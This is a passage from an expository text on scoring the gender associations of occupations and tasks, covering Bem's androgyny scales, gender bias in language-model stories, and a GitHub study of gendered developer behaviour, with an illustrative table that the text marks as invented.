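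A general preference for men can't explain all of the results, because the order of the occupations changed too. When asked directly, the models placed cooks closer to the female end of the scale than secretaries, but in the media cooks were far more male than secretaries. The size of the change for cooks is uncertain because the Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer", which would push the score towards men if the mistake stayed in the data.

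The media scores differed widely by language, corresponding to 84 per cent men in Hindi and 51 per cent in English. The published English figure is 51.3 per cent for American, Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian characters alike, which would be unlikely if each had been calculated separately. The researchers may have pooled the English output, and if so, the figures can't show whether stories in English about Indians differ from those about Americans.

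Unlike Barclay and Sami's UCA score, this score has a direction, so it can also show overcorrection. When Kazemi and colleagues told the models to represent genders in a balanced way, or not to default to a male protagonist, all but one overshot towards women.

### High on both, or on neither

The middle of a single scale is ambiguous. *Machine individuality* (2026) has models rate words from 1 for "very feminine" to 7 for "very masculine", with 4 for words that are neither. The scale has no separate rating for words with strong links to both, and a model would probably give those a 4 as well.

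*The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny* (Bem, 1974) replaced the single masculine-to-feminine scale of earlier personality tests with two separate scales of 20 traits each. The masculine traits include "assertive" and "has leadership abilities", and the feminine ones include "understanding" and "sympathetic". To choose them, Bem had 100 Stanford undergraduates rate how desirable American society considered about 400 traits, either for a man or for a woman. A trait qualified as masculine only if both male and female judges in each of two samples rated it significantly more desirable for a man, and the reverse applied to feminine traits.

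Bem then asked 917 students to describe themselves on these traits. The correlation between their masculinity and femininity scores was 0.11 for men and −0.14 for women at Stanford, and −0.02 for men and −0.07 for women at Foothill Junior College. Knowing how masculine a student's self-description was therefore gave almost no information about how feminine it was. If masculinity and femininity were opposites, the correlations would be close to −1.

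But in 1974 Bem still classified people by the difference between their two scores, and called those with a small difference *androgynous*. Someone who scores 6 on both scales and someone who scores 2 on both would each have a difference of zero. In *On the utility of alternative procedures for assessing psychological androgyny* (1977), Bem separated these two groups in a sample of 375 men and 290 women. The groups were alike on several questionnaires, but people low on both scales had lower self-esteem, and in earlier laboratory data they had responded less to a kitten. Bem concluded that the distinction was worth making, although the results were not consistent.

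*Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) applies the two scales to language models and splits each scale at the median. This gives four groups: masculine, feminine, androgynous (high on both) and undifferentiated (low on both). Four groups preserve more information than two, but they still need cut-offs, and Bem called the 1974 cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary".

The distinction could matter a lot for tasks. A single scale might put both mentoring and archiving files near zero, even though mentoring seems to need both leadership and understanding, and archiving needs neither in particular. But Bem measured people, and tasks may differ, because work that requires assertiveness might seldom require sympathy. Researchers could test this by having people rate each task twice, once for how strongly they link it with women and once for men.

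Researchers would also need to repeat the survey from time to time. Donnelly and Twenge (2017), in *Masculine and Feminine Traits on the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, 1993–2012*, combined 94 samples totaling 24,801 American college students. Women's masculinity scores had risen by 0.23 standard deviations since 1974. Donnelly and Twenge add that the traits in the inventory may no longer match people's stereotypes.

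### Scoring what developers do

A score can also be based on people's behaviour instead of their opinions. Vedres and Vasarhelyi (2019), in *Gendered behavior as a disadvantage in open source software development*, studied GitHub users' activity between 2009 and 2016. They inferred gender from first names and sampled 10,000 women, 10,000 men and 10,000 people whose gender they couldn't infer. They then trained a statistical model to predict gender from what users did, such as how many projects they owned, which kinds of programming they specialised in and whom they worked with. Each user's "femaleness" score was the model's estimated probability that the user was a woman.

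The median score was 0.55 for women and 0.42 for men. The groups overlapped heavily, and a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man about 71 per cent of the time.

Vedres and Vasarhelyi compared the effect of this score with the effect of gender. They measured success by stars, which users give to projects they find useful. With other factors at their averages, their model predicted 2.53 stars for a man with the median male score and 1.07 for a woman with the median female score. They attributed 84.5 per cent of that gap to behaviour and the rest to gender. Behaviour accounted for only 34.8 per cent of the gap in *survival*, meaning whether a user was still active the following year.

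Men with more female-typical behaviour also did worse. Predicted stars fell from 4.16 for a man at the lower quartile of the male scores (0.32) to 1.51 for one at the upper quartile (0.52). This fits the idea that some kinds of work bring less recognition whoever does them. A comparison of women with men would not show this difference among men.

But the 84.5 per cent is open to doubt for two reasons. Vedres and Vasarhelyi acknowledge that the data can't show whether the behaviour caused the success or the reverse, because both developed over the same years. The difference in stars between women and men also wasn't statistically significant without adjustment for other factors.

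A more serious problem is that the score depended most on the number of women a user had worked with, which isn't a type of work. If other users overlook projects because women run them, the analysis could attribute the resulting loss of stars to behaviour instead of gender.

The first names provide some evidence of discrimination against women for being women. The model predicted 2.74 stars for a woman with the rarest first name and 0.95 for a woman with the most common one, whose gender other users could recognise most easily. For men, how common the name was made no significant difference.

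Scores based on behaviour can also disagree with stereotypes. People tend to see front-end development (the part of a program that users see) as feminine and back-end development as masculine. But on GitHub, one front-end and one back-end specialisation leaned female, and another of each leaned male. A survey of developers' beliefs would probably have scored these specialisations differently. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because what people expect can differ from what they do.

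Vedres and Vasarhelyi's results are also evidence against adding scales without a clear need. They sorted users into 14 types of behaviour, and tried versions with 5 to 100 types to see whether one scale was too simple. In every version, the share of women in a type predicted its members' success, and the researchers concluded that a single dimension was enough. Their conclusion applies to predicting stars and survival, and the scale depended on first sorting people into women and men.

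### Mentoring on three scales

The scores in this table are invented. They show how one task, mentoring, might look at two employers if researchers separately scored its reward, its interpersonal content and which gender people expect to do it.

| Scale | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (0 to 10) | 2 | 7 |
| Interpersonal content (0 to 10) | 9 | 9 |
| Expected gender (−5 for men to +5 for women) | +2 | +2 |

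Employer A ignores mentoring when it decides on promotions, and employer B requires it for senior posts. Mentoring could be a pink task at A, if it also fits the rest of McKenna's description. It can't be one at B, because B rewards it. Someone who labelled tasks by supposed feminine competencies would call mentoring feminine in both cases, because its second and third scores are the same at A as at B.

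Each scale needs its own evidence. The reward score could come from promotion criteria and records, the interpersonal score from observers' ratings, and the gender expectation score from a staff survey about who is expected to do the mentoring. The survey could follow Bem's approach and ask about women and men separately, since people might expect mentoring both from senior men and from supportive women.

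The results from language models, such as DeepL's pronouns for mentoring and Llama 3.1's choices of applicant, belong with the third score because they concern gender associations. They are not a reason to change the reward score.

### When two groups are enough

Scoring each of 56 tasks in three ways would produce 168 scores, and testing that many for patterns would turn up some by chance. A two-way label is often better for a quick first screening. A team could start with a yes or no for each task and save detailed scoring for the doubtful cases. A wrong label does little harm if someone will check it later.

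Simple categories also make it easier to compare new results with old ones. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that two genders don't reflect many people's lives, but they kept the two categories so they could compare their results with employment statistics and media studies that use them.

They also tested how a coarser scale would affect the results. In the direct answers, they counted "most often" as "almost always", which reduced five possible scores to three and changed 53 per cent of the answers. The estimated shift towards men in the media fell from 0.72 to 0.54 points. The direction stayed the same, but the p-value in the stricter of their two tests rose from 0.002 to 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

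Coarse labels can therefore be good enough for finding the direction of a large difference, but they work badly for measuring its size. They also work badly for tasks near the boundary, such as grocery shopping at −0.01, where a change of 0.02 points would reverse the label.
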